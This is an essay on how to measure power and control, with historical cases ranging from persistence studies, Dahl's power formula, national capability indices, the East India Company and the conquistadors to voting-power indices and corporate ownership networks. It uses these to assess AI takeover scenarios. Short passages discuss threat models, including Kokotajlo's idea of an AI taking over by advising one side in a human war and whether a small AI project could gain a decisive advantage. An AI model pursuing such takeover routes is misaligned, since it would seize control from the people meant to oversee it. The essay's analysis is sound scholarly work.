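Economists have looked for the lasting effects of beliefs by comparing places that had different experiences long ago. Voigtländer and Voth, in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), studied hatred of Jews in Germany. When the plague arrived in 1348, many people accused Jews of poisoning wells. Of 325 towns with a confirmed Jewish community and clear records, 235 attacked it between 1348 and 1350. Jews had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550 and returned in larger numbers only from the seventeenth century.

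Nearly 600 years after the plague, defeat in the First World War led to another wave of hostility towards Jews. Attacks on them in the 1920s were six times as likely in the towns that had carried out medieval pogroms. The Nazi Party's share of the vote in 1928 was 1.5 times as high there, and people in those towns wrote more letters to *Der Stürmer*, a violently antisemitic newspaper. Voigtländer and Voth prefer the 1928 election to later ones because the party then still campaigned heavily against Jews and had not yet attracted large numbers of protest voters.

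Some of these effects are smaller than they sound. The Nazi vote averaged only 3.6% in the sample in 1928. Voigtländer and Voth found just 38 communities with major attacks before the Nazis took power, so at least 197 of the 235 towns with medieval pogroms had none. The medieval record helps predict where violence was more likely, but using it to predict an attack in each of those towns would have been wrong in most cases.

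The link was weaker in towns with a tradition of long-distance trade, such as those in the Hanseatic League, and in cities that grew quickly after 1750. This fits the explanation that parents passed the hostility on to their children in small towns where few outsiders settled. Public rituals may have helped pass it on. For example, the Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated a pogrom of 1337 every year until 1968.

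*The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nunn and Wantchekon, 2011) examines whether the slave trade left people in Africa less trusting. Raiders took most of the early captives, but people later also sold neighbours and relatives they had kidnapped or tricked. Of 144 former slaves whom a missionary interviewed in the 1840s, almost 20% said that relatives or friends had sold them. Distrusting others would have been sensible in such conditions, and parents might have kept teaching their children to do so after the trade ended.

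Nunn and Wantchekon combined a 2005 survey of about 20,000 people in 17 countries with estimates of how many slaves traders had taken from each of 185 ethnic groups. Respondents rated their trust in neighbours from 0 (none) to 3 (a lot). People from groups with heavier losses gave lower ratings, by about 0.15 points for each standard deviation of losses, after allowing for age, education, occupation and other differences. The slave trade accounted for only about 1% of the variation in trust between individuals.

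Groups that already trusted others least might have sold more people, so Nunn and Wantchekon also used each group's distance from the coast, which affected how many people slave traders took. Groups further inland trust their neighbours more today. In Asia and Europe, where this trade did not operate, distance from the coast had no clear relationship with trust. Nunn and Wantchekon also compared the history of each person's ethnic group with the history of the place where that person now lives, and found that the group's history mattered at least twice as much. People who move take their beliefs with them but leave local courts and officials behind, so this suggests that families passed on much of the mistrust.

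### Could these results be accidents of geography?

The economist Morgan Kelly argued in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that many studies of this kind greatly overstate their certainty. Nearby places resemble each other in soil, religion, wealth and much else, so a hundred neighbouring towns provide far less information than a hundred unrelated ones. Kelly created maps of random numbers in which nearby places had similar values, and found that one map often appeared to predict another with extremely high statistical significance. He then replaced the historical variable in more than two dozen published studies with this kind of noise. In many of them, the noise fitted the modern outcome better than the original variable had.

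Nunn and Wantchekon anticipated part of the problem and recalculated their margins of error to allow for similarity between places within five degrees of each other, roughly 550 kilometres at the equator. The margins hardly changed, but that correction doesn't account for similarity over longer distances. The estimated effect on trust in neighbours is 4.7 times its standard error, and the usual minimum is about 2. The ratio would fall below that minimum if the 185 ethnic groups contained only as much information as 32 unrelated ones. Their use of distance from the coast doesn't solve the problem, because that distance changes smoothly across the map, as Kelly's noise does. The comparison with Asia and Europe is a better answer, though continents differ in many other ways.

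The German study has a stronger defence. Göppingen attacked its Jews during the plague but nearby Kirchheim did not, and Reutlingen and Tübingen differed in the same way. Voigtländer and Voth use such differences between towns within 25 kilometres of each other, which a pattern that varies gradually across Germany can't easily explain. Their result is probably the more reliable of the two, and it is reasonable evidence that an attitude can last for centuries. But it gives little support to Keynes, because no philosopher or economist planned what those towns passed on.

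### How much of the original aim survives?

An idea may spread widely after losing most of what its originator cared about. Fidelity is the degree to which the originator's aims survive in the version that spread. One could try to measure it by listing those aims, giving each a weight and estimating how far later followers acted on them. If influence were scored as the number of followers multiplied by fidelity, a doctrine with a billion followers and 10% fidelity would score higher than one with 50 million followers and 80% fidelity. The weights would be open to dispute, since rival followers usually disagree about which aims matter most.

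Confucius, who died in 479 BC, wanted rulers to govern by moral example and proper ritual. He thought that ruling by punishment teaches people to avoid punishment without teaching them shame. He spent years looking for a ruler who would follow his advice, but none did for long. His followers were one school among many when the state of Qin unified China in 221 BC. Qin's ministers favoured strict laws, harsh penalties and central control. In 213 BC the chancellor Li Si complained that scholars were using the past to criticise the present, and the emperor ordered everyone except scholars at court to hand over their copies of the classics for burning.

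The Qin dynasty collapsed within a few years, and the Han dynasty that followed gradually changed course. In 136 BC Emperor Wu reserved official scholarly posts for experts in the five classics associated with Confucius. Twelve years later he founded an academy to train future officials in them. Knowledge of Confucian texts eventually became the main route into government, and the civil service examinations lasted until 1905, giving Confucius a wider and longer influence than all but a few thinkers.

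The Han dynasty followed Confucius's teaching only in part. Its emperors kept much of Qin's centralised administration and many of its punishments. Emperor Xuan, a few generations after Wu, told his heir that the dynasty had always mixed moral government with rule by force. The scholar Dong Zhongshu, who urged Wu to favour Confucian teaching, combined it with a theory that floods and eclipses were Heaven's warnings to the ruler, a subject Confucius had said very little about. Some of Confucius's ideas survived, including respect for parents, the importance of ritual and the belief that educated men should advise the ruler. Historians disagree about how Confucian Wu's government was.

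Dividing the credit is also difficult. Without Confucius there would have been no Confucian doctrine for the Han to adopt, and without Wu, or some later emperor with the same policy, Confucianism might have remained one school among several. Each man could have a contingency close to 1 for the same outcome, so the contributions of everyone involved can add up to far more than the whole effect. A ranking of individuals by contingency would therefore count many historical effects several times.

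### Can the dead dominate anything?

Confucius had been dead for 343 years when Wu made his decision. He arguably still came to dominate China, because millions of people organised their families and careers around his teaching, often without considering any alternative. Someone who has shaped what people want doesn't need to watch or threaten them, as a ruler does. The dead can also bind the living directly, as when a court enforces a will or applies a constitution that nobody alive voted for. If dominance means that other people's behaviour follows one person's aims, it doesn't seem to matter whether that person is alive.

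The argument against is that a dead person can't respond to anything. Confucius could not object to Dong's interpretation of eclipses, or withdraw his approval from an emperor who used his name and kept Qin's punishments. Living followers chose which texts to teach and how to interpret them, and could have chosen differently. A living thinker without power is only slightly better off, because he can protest but can't make anyone listen. Even if a moral code became a singleton in Bostrom's sense, its author would have no more say than anyone else.

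One way to judge a particular case is to ask what would have happened if the originator had wanted something different. Suppose Confucius had praised strict laws and harsh punishments. If the Han would then have governed more harshly, his aims were directing events long after his death. If Emperor Wu would instead have picked another sage whose teaching suited him, the emperor was in charge and Confucius supplied a respectable name. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since Wu's officials could reinterpret the classics, but only within limits. That is enough to call Confucius extremely influential, but it seems better to reserve "dominate" for the doctrine and the people who could enforce it.

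## Physical and coercive control

Unlike Confucius, Emperor Wu could choose which scholars to employ and punish officials who disobeyed him. This kind of coercive control usually rests on armies, police and weapons, though a supplier can also coerce a customer by threatening to cut it off. It is probably what most people mean when they talk of someone taking over the world. Coercive control is hard to measure because people who expect to lose a fight often give in before it starts.

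### Power as a difference in probability

About a century ago the German sociologist Max Weber defined power as people's chance of getting their own way "even against the resistance of others". The sociology website Who Rules America quotes this definition and says sociologists strongly favour it. The definition makes power a matter of degree. But a high chance of getting one's way is weak evidence of power if everyone would have done the same thing anyway.

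Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), dealt with this problem. Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They would all do so, and nobody would think he had any power over them. A policeman who sends the traffic down a side street does have power, because the drivers would otherwise have gone straight on. Dahl therefore measured power as a difference:

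A's power over B = P(B does x if A acts) − P(B does x if A does not act)

Suppose a government threatens to jail shipowners who trade with its enemy. With the threat, the probability that a given shipowner stops trading is 0.9. Without it, the probability is 0.2, because the voyage is dangerous anyway. The government's power over the shipowner in this matter is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Measuring that power only by the share of shipowners who stopped would overestimate it.

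The result depends on what A does and what A wants from B. Dahl gave the example of a student who has a 0.01 probability of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from Dahl makes no difference, so his power is zero. If he threatens to fail the student, the probability rises to 0.99, so his power is 0.98. The measure can also be negative, as when a father asks his son to stay at home and mow the lawn and the boy always goes swimming as a result.

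Dahl did not think such figures could be combined into a single score. He could get ten students to take an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could keep about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He saw no way to say who had more power without first deciding how to compare exams with parking. The same problem affects any claim that one party has more power over the world than another. Such a claim is easier to check if it specifies who would have to obey and what they would have to do.

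Dahl and two colleagues tried the method on 34 US senators, using votes from 1946 to 1954. Pat McCarran ranked as the least powerful on foreign policy but was in the top group on taxes and the economy. The researchers had no record of what each senator did before a vote, so they used the vote as a sign of which side the senator had worked for. Dahl recognised a serious flaw in this, which he called the problem of the chameleon. A senator who only guessed the winning side and voted with it would appear to be among the most powerful. A small country that always joins the winning side in a war could look powerful for the same reason.

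### Issues that never come up and wants that someone has shaped

In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that researchers who study only open decisions miss the power to keep an issue from coming up. Matthew Crenson later found an example in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Gary depended mainly on one company, U.S. Steel. Local politicians expected the company to object to a law and avoided the subject, so it hardly needed to argue against one.

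Dahl's formula can cover this case if x is "the council debates a pollution law". A's action is harder to identify, because U.S. Steel mostly stayed silent. Crenson's solution was to compare Gary, which depended on a single employer, with a town that did not, so that the presence of such a company took the place of an action.

The social theorist Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that the most effective way to avoid resistance is to shape what people want, so that they never think of objecting. Suppose 20% of people would pay a tax voluntarily and 90% would pay under a ruler's threat. The threat raises the share who pay by 70 percentage points, so it has a power of 0.7. After thirty years of schooling in the duty to obey, 90% pay voluntarily. A measure based on threats alone would now put the ruler's power at zero, even though the schooling has raised payment by the same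 70 points.

Shaping what people want overlaps with the lasting influence of ideas, so counting it under both criteria would count it twice. One reasonable approach is to treat beliefs that people hold without pressure as influence, and to count as coercion only what rests on force, such as Qin's order to hand over the classics for burning. The two are often hard to separate, because burning some books makes people more likely to be persuaded by others. Another difficulty with Lukes's idea is that an observer who thinks a ruler has distorted contented people's wants must claim to know their real interests better than they do.

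### Two ways to misjudge power

Peter Morriss's *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987) describes two common errors. The vehicle fallacy is mistaking the resources that give someone power for the power itself. The exercise fallacy is thinking that people have power only when they use it.

Ranking countries' power by counting their tanks commits the vehicle fallacy, which is to mistake resources for power. Dahl described resources as "inert, passive" because they don't change anyone else's behaviour until someone uses them or threatens to. Holsti, in *The Concept of Power in the Study of International Relations*, objected that writers who use "power" to mean a country's armed forces are discussing its military capability, not its influence. The United States had far greater resources than North Vietnam but could not make it give up the war.

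An army has power even in peacetime, just as a robber with a loaded gun has power over a cashier without firing it. If the robber does fire, the threat has failed. Counting battles or punishments can therefore make a ruler look weak when nobody dares to resist.

A threat works only if the other side knows about it. Pimpale distinguishes weapons that a country can reveal and still use, such as nuclear missiles, from those that would stop working if others knew about them, such as a secret swarm of drones. The owner of a secret weapon might be able to destroy an enemy with it but cannot use it to frighten anyone into obeying. Pimpale expects secret weapons to do more harm because their owners can benefit from them only by using them.

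Nobody can directly observe what an actor could make others do if it tried, so researchers estimate it from resources or from past conflicts.

### Is China or the United States stronger?

The most widely used measure of national power is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which the political scientist J. David Singer created in the 1960s. The data set behind it, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers the years 1816 to 2022. The index is the average of a country's shares of six world totals:

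CINC = (population + urban population + iron and steel production + energy consumption + military spending + military personnel) / 6

In 2007 China scored 0.199 and the United States 0.142. Steel explains most of the 0.057 gap. China made about 36% of the world's steel that year and the United States about 7%, and a sixth of that difference is 0.048. Few people would now judge a country's military strength mainly by its steel, though steel was a sensible measure for the wars Singer was studying.

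The equal weights also make the index sensitive to errors. One version of the data gave Russia 15.2 million military personnel in 2000 instead of about 1 million. According to Correlates of War, correcting this typing error cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

Michael Beckley, by contrast, wants to count only what a country has left after the costs of looking after its own people. Nobody has figures for those costs going back two centuries, so he uses a rough substitute, which he took from the economic historian Paul Bairoch:

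power = GDP × GDP per head

Bursa's *The world's largest economies in 2026* reports International Monetary Fund projections of $31.8 trillion for the American economy and about $20.7 trillion for China's. With populations of about 342 million and 1.4 billion, GDP per head is about $93,000 and $14,800. Multiplying trillions by thousands gives:

| Measure | China | United States | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
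| CINC, 2007 | 0.199 | 0.142 | China, by 1.4 times |
| GDP × GDP per head, 2026, at market exchange rates | 306 | 2,957 | United States, by 9.7 times |
| GDP × GDP per head, 2026, adjusted for prices | 1,352 | 2,957 | United States, by 2.2 times |

The last row adjusts for a dollar buying more in China. On that basis China has the larger economy, by $11.7 trillion according to Statistics Times (2026), but the United States still leads on Beckley's measure. The different years don't explain the opposite rankings either, because in 2007, the year of the CINC scores, the United States scored about 70 times as high as China on Beckley's measure at market exchange rates.

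The rankings differ mainly because of how the two formulas handle population. CINC counts people as a strength, and counts city dwellers twice. Beckley's formula equals GDP squared divided by population. If a country's population doubled and its output stayed the same, its CINC score would rise and its score on Beckley's measure would halve. Halving the score seems too severe, since extra people can at least serve as soldiers. The ratios in the table also don't measure power in Dahl's sense, so a lead of 9.7 times doesn't mean that the United States can make China do 9.7 times as many things.

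Some historical cases support Beckley. China's economy was larger than Britain's when Britain defeated it in the First Opium War (1839–1842). CINC put the Soviet Union ahead of the United States for much of the 1980s, shortly before the Soviet collapse. Beckley's measure also has the better record at predicting who wins great-power conflicts, but there have been few such wars, and most involved several countries on each side.

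CINC predicts outcomes poorly across a larger set of conflicts. Researchers usually turn the scores into a capability ratio, which is one side's score divided by the sum of both. For China against the United States in 2007, it would be 0.58. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found this ratio "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to war. They then used machine learning to build a new score from the same data, and it predicted outcomes about ten times better. The data on the six resources therefore contain useful information, much of which the simple ratio loses. No similar test has compared Beckley's measure with the new score across all disputes, so it is too early to call either the best predictor.

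A country can lead on any of these measures without being able to coerce its main rival. The political scientist Jennifer Lind (2024) took an agreed list of the great powers between 1820 and 1990 and compared their strength on common measures. Many had only a quarter or a third of the leading country's GDP. The Soviet Union competed with the United States for decades with at most about 44% of US GDP, while China is now at 65% on the projections above.

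Lind concludes that the world again has two superpowers, and that overtaking the United States is the wrong benchmark for China. She thinks Japan and Germany have large enough economies to be great powers but are unlikely to build the necessary armed forces. India and Russia are close to her economic thresholds but far below her threshold for military spending. Her method measures what a country needs to resist the strongest country, which is much less than it needs to equal it. To dominate the world by coercion, an actor would need a far larger lead than the United States has over China.

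### The East India Company: ruler in India, subject in London

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. The company had little power on land for its first century and a half. It went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686 and lost. In 1690 it had to ask the emperor Aurangzeb for a pardon and pay a fine of 150,000 rupees.

The empire broke up into competing states after Aurangzeb's death, which gave the company its chance. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal with about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000. Much of the larger army never fought, because Clive had conspired with one of its commanders, Mir Jafar, and promised him the throne. In 1765, after the company won another victory, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, which had about 20 million people.

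Warren Hastings, the East India Company's governor, estimated that at least a third of Bengal's inhabitants had died in the famine of 1769 and 1770, but he also reported that the company had collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768. Few of the surviving farmers would have paid so much voluntarily, so the company's power over them, in Dahl's sense, must have been close to 1.

Estimates of the East India Company's army in the first years of the nineteenth century range from about 155,000 to 260,000 men, most of them Indian. By the 1850s the company governed most of India, either directly or through princes who depended on it, and ruled more people than any other company has. The subcontinent then had more than 200 million people, at least a sixth of humanity.

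The East India Company had much less success beyond India. In China, officials confined its traders to the port of Canton and made them deal with licensed merchants. The company could not change these rules, and China opened more ports only after the British government went to war.

Parliament in London could also overrule the company, and did so more and more. In 1773, when the company was close to bankruptcy, Parliament approved a loan of £1.4 million but passed a law to regulate the company's government in India. A law of 1784 set up a Board of Control, through which ministers could direct the company's political and military affairs. Parliament ended most of the company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and its monopoly of trade with China in 1833. In 1858 the Crown took over the company's territories and army.

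The East India Company had influence in London. Many members of Parliament owned its shares, and in 1783 its supporters helped George III defeat a bill that would have taken away the directors' control. The government that had proposed the bill fell. But this was lobbying, and the company could not have sent its army to London to stop Parliament from passing the India Act the next year.

The directors could not always compel their own employees either. A letter to India and its reply could take a year, and governors often started wars without waiting for permission. Richard Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, conquered so much territory at such expense that the directors eventually had him recalled. His conquests made the company more powerful in India but showed how little its owners controlled it. The company was barely a strategic unit, because its owners and the commanders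 of its troops often wanted different things.

The East India Company's hold on India depended on the obedience of its Indian soldiers, who outnumbered British soldiers there by about five to one in 1857. That year most of the Bengal army mutinied or was disarmed. British forces and loyal Indian troops defeated the rebellion, but the company lost its power to govern India as a result. It had dominated most of the subcontinent for decades, but it had never been able to keep that position against the wishes of the British state.

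### Cortés, Pizarro and their allies

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, within two and a half years. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler, Atahualpa, in 1532 with only 168 men. A reader commenting on Grace's summary of Bostrom cited these conquests as examples of a decisive strategic advantage. The reader argued that a few hundred men with better technology had conquered an empire without reinforcements, and that it could not have been luck because it happened twice.

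Cortés did receive reinforcements. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a larger Spanish force to arrest him, and he defeated its commander and recruited most of the men. He also had native allies, above all the people of Tlaxcala. They were old enemies of the Aztecs and had fought the Spaniards before joining them. When he besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521, he had fewer than 1,000 Spaniards and at least tens of thousands of allied troops. Another reader in the same discussion pointed out that local rebels had joined the Spaniards "in droves", and a third stressed disease and hostage-taking.

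The historian Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that the Spaniards' native allies greatly outnumbered them and that the conquest was partly a war among native peoples. Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) gives more weight to steel weapons, horses and smallpox. Daniel Kokotajlo accepted in the discussion that the Spaniards had local help but did not think it weakened the example. He was considering how an AI might take over, perhaps by advising one side in a human war, and argued that the party in charge at the end has won even if others did most of the fighting.

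The events of 1520 suggest that Spanish weapons alone were not enough to take Tenochtitlan. Cortés had entered the city peacefully and taken its ruler, Moctezuma, hostage, but that summer the inhabitants drove the Spaniards out, killing hundreds of them and many of their allies. The city fell only after smallpox had struck it and Cortés had returned with a larger coalition. The allies alone were probably not enough either, since one of them, Tlaxcala, had fought the Aztecs for decades without taking their capital.

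By Dahl's measure, Cortés needed little power over the Tlaxcalans to persuade them to attack Tenochtitlan, because they already wanted to defeat the Aztecs. Before the victory, he probably could not have made them pay heavy tribute to Spain or fight for something they opposed. Even afterwards, Tlaxcala kept its own local government and won some exemptions from the Spanish Crown, so its people were not entirely mistaken about the bargain, though many other allies did worse.

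Pizarro also arrived just after Atahualpa had won a civil war against his half-brother Huáscar, and many of Huáscar's supporters were willing to help the Spaniards. While Pizarro held Atahualpa prisoner, Atahualpa's subjects brought a room full of gold to try to buy his freedom. Pizarro could therefore compel people far from his small camp to hand over treasure, but only because they obeyed Atahualpa. He still had Atahualpa executed in 1533, and then needed another Inca to rule through.

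That arrangement failed in 1536, when Manco Inca, whom Pizarro had put on the throne, rebelled and besieged fewer than 200 Spaniards in Cusco for months. The Spaniards survived with the help of native troops, but an independent Inca state lasted in the mountains until 1572, so the conquest took forty years to complete.

Spain gained lasting control of both empires, so Kokotajlo is right that local help does not disprove a takeover. But that help makes the Spaniards a poor example of what a few hundred men can do by superior technology alone. In the long run, the Spanish state held control rather than the conquistadors. The Crown sent its own officials to govern Mexico and never made Cortés viceroy. Rival Spaniards killed Pizarro in 1541, and when his brother Gonzalo led a revolt to keep control of Peru, a royal official defeated and executed him.

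### What the atomic bomb could not compel

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 did not make Stalin accept the Baruch plan. It also did not stop the Soviet Union from bringing Eastern Europe under communist rule. If there was a 5% chance that Stalin would have given up Poland with the American monopoly and a 3% chance without it, American power over that decision was only 0.02, the difference between the two.

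One reason is that the United States had far fewer atomic bombs than most people assumed. It had about nine in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and fifty in mid-1948. A crew of 39 men needed about two days to assemble each one, and only about thirty aircraft could carry them. In 1948 the Soviet Union cut off the roads and railways to western Berlin. The United States moved B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but none could carry atomic bombs. American and British aircraft supplied the city with food and coal throughout the blockade, which lasted eleven months.

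In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned attack with 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. The committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. These findings support the reader in Grace's discussion who thought that losing some cities might not have broken the Soviet Union. They also make it doubtful that the United States had a decisive strategic advantage before the first Soviet test that August.

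The monopoly may still have given the United States some power. If Stalin would otherwise have invaded Western Europe, the fear of atomic bombs had the important effect of stopping him. But historians cannot observe what he would have done without that fear, and he may never have intended to invade. Concluding from the lack of an attack that the bombs had no effect would be the exercise fallacy.

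The American advantage grew for a few years after the monopoly ended, because the United States built bombs and long-range bombers much faster than the Soviet Union. Pimpale dates the period of greatest advantage from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, when only the United States had practical means of delivering atomic weapons. Some senior officers wanted to attack before the Soviet Union caught up. President Eisenhower refused because of the number of people it would kill, saying "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." By then the United States could have done much more damage than in 1948, but ruling the Soviet Union would have required troops to occupy it, and the United States had sent most of its wartime army home.

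Even a successful attack would not have put the bomb's makers in charge. Grace comments that the United States may have been able to dominate the world, but that any small group involved would have found it hard. The scientists at Los Alamos knew how to build the weapon, and several tried to prevent its use against Japan or to put it under international control. But the president still made the decisions, and he commanded the aircraft and could replace the scientists.

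## How large a share gives control, and whether control lasts

Control does not grow in proportion to share. One extra percentage point can give control or change nothing, depending on who owns the rest. Someone with 51% of the votes in a company can win every ordinary vote there. In 1948 the United States owned every atomic bomb in the world but still could not make Stalin give up Poland. Courts have rules of thumb for markets. In *AKZO*, for example, the court treated a 50% market share as evidence of dominance.

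### Votes and voting power

Voting gives the clearest way to measure this. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, published a method in 1965, though the British scientist Lionel Penrose had described the same idea in 1946. One lists every group of voters large enough to win, and then marks each member whose departure would make the group lose. That member's vote is critical. The Banzhaf index is a voter's share of all the critical votes:

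Banzhaf index = voter's critical votes / all voters' critical votes

Suppose three shareholders, A, B and C, have 50%, 49% and 1% of a company, and a proposal needs more than 50% to pass. There are three winning groups:

| Winning group | Votes | Whose vote is critical |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99% | A and B |
| A and C | 51% | A and C |
| A, B and C | 100% | A only |

A has three of the five critical votes, and B and C have one each, so their power is 60%, 20% and 20%. B has no more power than C, although it owns 49 times as many shares. If A now buys one percentage point from B, about a fiftieth of B's shares, the holdings become 51%, 48% and 1%. A can then win alone and nobody can win without A, so the index is 100% for A and zero for B and C.

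A shareholder can control a large company with far less than half the votes. Suppose five shareholders have 20% each. If four of them vote at random, the fifth decides the result three times in eight. Now suppose one shareholder has 20% and 800 others have 0.1% each. If the small holders vote at random, their votes will nearly always split close to evenly, so the large holder decides the result almost every time. Even a 3% holder would decide the result about two times in three if nearly a thousand such small holders owned the rest.

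Leech (2002), in *An empirical comparison of the performance of classical power indices*, calculated two indices for a large sample of British firms and compared them with evidence from case studies and experts about when a large shareholder is effectively in control. The Banzhaf index fitted this evidence much better than its main alternative, the Shapley-Shubik index. The Shapley-Shubik index measures how often each voter turns a group into a winning one when voters join one at a time. In the example with 50%, 49% and 1%, it gives 67%, 17% and 17%.

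Power also depends on the voting rule. The United States had about 18% of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, and some of the fund's decisions require 85%, so the United States could block those by itself. Leech notes that people often describe its share of the votes as 18% of the voting power.

Both indices assign each combination of votes a probability by a fixed rule, regardless of who agrees with whom. If B and C in the first example are sisters who always vote together, they have 50% between them and A can do nothing without them. The indices measure the power that comes from the rules and the holdings, so one still has to find out about alliances separately.

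### Who controls the world's companies?

Ownership is often indirect. Suppose an investor owns 10% of a company and controls a firm that owns another 45%. The investor then controls a 55% majority, but the list of shareholders shows only two separate minority holdings. Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki (2023), in *The flow of corporate control in the global ownership network*, model how control passes from ultimate owners through intermediate shareholders.

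In *The network of global corporate control*, Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011) tried to trace ownership links worldwide. They used a 2007 database to identify 43,060 transnational corporations, roughly defined as companies with a stake of at least 10% in firms in more than one country. They then followed these links down to every subsidiary and up to every shareholder they could find, which produced a network of about 600,000 firms and people with a million links between them.

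Ownership is a matter of record, but control has to be estimated. In their main model, a shareholder with more than half of a company has full control of it and the others have none. They measured the value of each company by its revenue, v, and added up everything that each owner controls, directly or through others:

network control of i = sum over all companies j of C(i, j) × (v(j) + network control of j)

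C(i, j) is shareholder i's control over company j, from 0 to 1. Suppose firm A owns 60% of firm B, which has revenue of $10 million, and B owns 60% of firm C, which has revenue of $20 million. A's control over each firm is 1, so its network control is their combined revenue of $30 million, although it is entitled to only 36% of C's profits.

This sum is far too high when companies own shares in each other, because it counts the same revenue again on each pass around the ownership loop. In a test network of six firms worth 1 each, the uncorrected method gave one firm a value of 55. After Vitali and colleagues removed the loops, the value fell to 4.7.

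"The Network of Global Corporate Control" found that 737 shareholders, 0.6% of the owners and companies it ranked, had 80% of the control over the revenue of all transnational corporations. Revenue itself was much less concentrated, with the largest 4.4% by revenue accounting for 80% of the total. Walmart was among the largest companies in the world by revenue but had no network control, because it owned no shares in other transnational corporations.

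The network had a core of about 1,300 firms that owned shares in each other, directly or through a chain of other firms. Within this core, a group of 147 transnational corporations, most of them banks, insurers or fund managers, had nearly 40% of the total control. Two other models, which leave minority shareholders some control, gave similar results, with between 122 and 151 firms in the group. Vitali and colleagues called the group an economic "super-entity", which suggests a single organisation, but they also said that no study had shown whether it had ever acted as a bloc. Without such evidence, the group counts as 147 separate firms, many of them competitors, rather than as a strategic unit.

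The more common objection is that many of these firms hold shares for other people. The Depository Trust Company, number 39 on the list of top holders, keeps shares for brokers and banks and has no say in how companies are run. A similar ranking of share owners in The Conversation distinguishes such nominees from fund managers, who invest other people's money but make the decisions themselves. According to the article, removing the nominees makes little difference to the global picture, so the objection has to be about the fund managers.

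Fund managers have become more important since 2007. *Corporate financialization in the age of asset managers* (Bua, Dosi and colleagues, 2026) finds that they now hold 40% of the top 15% of the world's listed shares. They control the votes attached to these shares, but the dividends and capital gains belong to their clients. The managers receive a fee, usually a small percentage of the money they look after, so their economic capture is modest despite their enormous voting power.

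It is less clear whether they use that power. An index fund has to own shares in every company in its index, so it cannot threaten to sell its stake in one that ignores its wishes. It also gains little if one company takes customers from another, since it holds shares in both. Bua and colleagues conclude that fund managers care more about the whole stock market than about any single firm. Vitali and colleagues cite evidence that Fidelity's funds voted against company management on 33% of the governance proposals studied, compared with more than 60% on average in 11 other cases. One suggested reason is that Fidelity also wanted to run those companies' pension plans. But shareholders can also put pressure on company managers in private, so votes don't show all of their influence.

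Suppose three fund managers each hold 7% of a company and small shareholders own the rest. By the same calculation as before, any two of the three will win almost every vote if they agree. That gives them real power over who sits on the board. It is much weaker evidence that they control what the company makes or whom it employs, because shareholders seldom vote on those matters. A manager could also lose this power if clients disliked how it used their shares and took their money elsewhere.

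The ranking also changes with the method. Governments appear only further down Vitali and colleagues' list. *The power of corporate control in the global ownership network* (2020), an earlier article by Mizuno and his co-authors, applies a voting-power index to indirect holdings. Its results differ greatly from those of other measures, and it finds governments among the "hidden influencers". The safest conclusion is that control over companies is more concentrated than their sales, but the number of controllers depends on how control is modelled.

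### Why small groups rarely outgrow the world

A shareholder can buy control of a company that already exists. A group that wants to overtake the world economy has to grow faster than everyone else, and most groups rely on others for nearly all of their progress. Yudkowsky made this point about Engelbart's laboratory in 2008. Suppose a group creates 1% of the technical progress it uses and gets the other 99% from outside. If it makes its own work 50% more productive, its overall progress improves by:

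1% × 50% = 0.5%

He thought such a small gain would be lost in the noise, since companies and universities routinely put obstacles in their scientists' way that slow them by more than 10%. For its own improvements to double its overall progress, the group would have to work about a hundred times as fast as before. Yudkowsky thought the exception would be a tool that was itself a mind and could do more and more of the work now done by outsiders. The 1% would then rise towards 100%, and the calculation would no longer be a reason to expect the rest of the world to keep up.

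Paul Christiano made a similar estimate in a guest note for Grace's reading group. He thought a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That would bring the team to $10 trillion, about an eighth of annual world output, which was then about $80 trillion. Christiano acknowledged that this was still a modest fraction, and added that a 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces.

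He thinks such jumps are rare mostly for commercial reasons. A new technology is worth more when more people use it, so a small group that has one normally earns most by selling or leasing it to everyone. During a war, the group may prefer to keep the technology from the enemy, but its allies want to share it, and the result is a few large coalitions.

One reader, diegocaleiro, replied that a project doesn't need half the world's output, because control of a small, well-chosen part, such as the armies of all the countries in the northern hemisphere, might be enough. The reader added that a project could also steal what others produce. Christiano answered that stealing would require the project to be better at theft than everyone else, and that AI looks more suited to production than to war, which needs expensive equipment.

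Christiano thought one version of the argument was more realistic. The importance of an asset, such as AI research capacity, might rise so abruptly that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources would hold 90% of what mattered. He still thought this unlikely, because the change would have to be both fast and unexpected. If others saw it coming, they would bid up the asset's price or build their own.

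The reply about key assets is partly right, because a tiny firm at a chokepoint can be very hard to replace. But a supplier such as ASML can refuse to sell its machines and still be unable to stop a government from seizing its factories. A few key assets can give lasting control only if they include a means of defending them.

### Could one economy outgrow all the others?

Countries start with much larger shares than companies do. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the leading country in AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. He calls the argument speculative.

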